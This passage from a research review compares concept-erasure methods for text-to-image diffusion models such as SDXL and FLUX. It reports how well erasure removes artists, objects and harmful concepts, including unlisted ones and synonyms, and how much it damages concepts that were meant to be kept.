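On newer models, when other concepts survive well, it is often because the erasure barely worked. In *EMPTY SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) used UCE to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, and CLIP still recognized his style in 86% of pictures, down from 100%. Picasso's style survived in 98%. They attribute this to the model's size. UCE spreads many tiny changes across all the parameters in the key and value matrices, and SDXL has about 340 million of these, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

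The researchers' own method, SPACE, adds a penalty to UCE's loss that sets 80% to 90% of those parameters to zero and makes larger changes to the rest. Erasing Van Gogh with SPACE reduced him to 72% of pictures but also reduced Picasso from 100% to 58%. When the researchers erased Monet as well as Van Gogh, Picasso remained in 92% of pictures. Erasing more concepts evidently doesn't always do more damage, though the researchers chose the strength of the penalty separately for each experiment, which could explain the difference.

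UCE had the same weakness on FLUX.1-dev, which uses a transformer. In nudity tests by Lee and colleagues, one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 88% of the time on the original model, 65% after UCE, and 41% after ESD. UCE barely changed the CLIP score on everyday captions, from 0.308 to 0.309, but an edit that leaves most of the target in place can easily preserve everything else.

*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) presents a method for erasing several concepts from Flux at once. Some concepts are harder to erase than others, so the method trains on those more often and gives them more weight. It also sets the overall balance between erasing and preserving based on the concept with the worst results. A benchmark for long erasure lists could similarly report the damage to the worst-affected concept left off the list, because an average over hundreds of concepts can hide the complete loss of one.

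### Harmful concepts left off the list

There is little evidence on the second question. The experiments with artists and celebrities can't answer it, because the researchers wanted to keep every concept they left out of the erasure.

In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues tried AlignGuard on 200 harmful concepts missing from CoProV2. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it suppressed them about as well as the concepts CoProV2 lists. On SDXL, the unsafe rate fell by 87% for the unlisted concepts, from 0.45 to 0.06, and by 82% on CoProV2's test prompts.

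That is a strong result for the merged adapter, but it combines all seven categories, so readers can't tell whether left-out kinds of violence fell as much as left-out sexual concepts. Some of the 200 may also be near-synonyms of trained concepts, such as "slaughter" for "homicide", which would make the test easier than it sounds.

The personalized method of Lei and colleagues, which taught the model to tell harms apart, did much worse on left-out harms than on trained ones. Training against harm in general may therefore remove left-out harms more reliably, but two methods that differ in many other ways are too few to settle this.

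Lu and colleagues erased ten everyday objects one at a time, then prompted the model for each object using three synonyms. After UCE erased "automobile", CLIP recognized an automobile in 5% of the images prompted with that word, but in 37% of those prompted with "car", "vehicle" or "motorcar". After it erased "truck", the figures were 21% for that word and 50% for its synonyms. These objects are harmless, so the evidence is indirect, but an edit tied to particular names could miss an unlisted harm in the same way.

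MACE handled the other names better, leaving the erased objects recognizable in 11% of pictures on average, and the nine objects it was not erasing were still recognizable in 97%. Erasure can therefore spread to unlisted forms of the target without spreading to everything else. But these objects were as different as frogs and ships, and some harmless concepts may be much more similar to a harmful one.

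CoProV2 labels every prompt with its concept, so researchers could use it for a test within one category. They could leave a tenth of the violence concepts out of training, train an adapter on the rest, and measure how much it suppresses the omitted violence concepts, sexual concepts, and harmless neighbors such as boxing and surgery. In the tests of AlignGuard's seven adapters, training on the matching category made a difference of only about 0.02, so the adapter would probably suppress the omitted violence concepts sharply. Its effect on the harmless neighbors is harder to predict, and a model that replaced every boxing match with an unrelated scene could still score very well on the other two measures.
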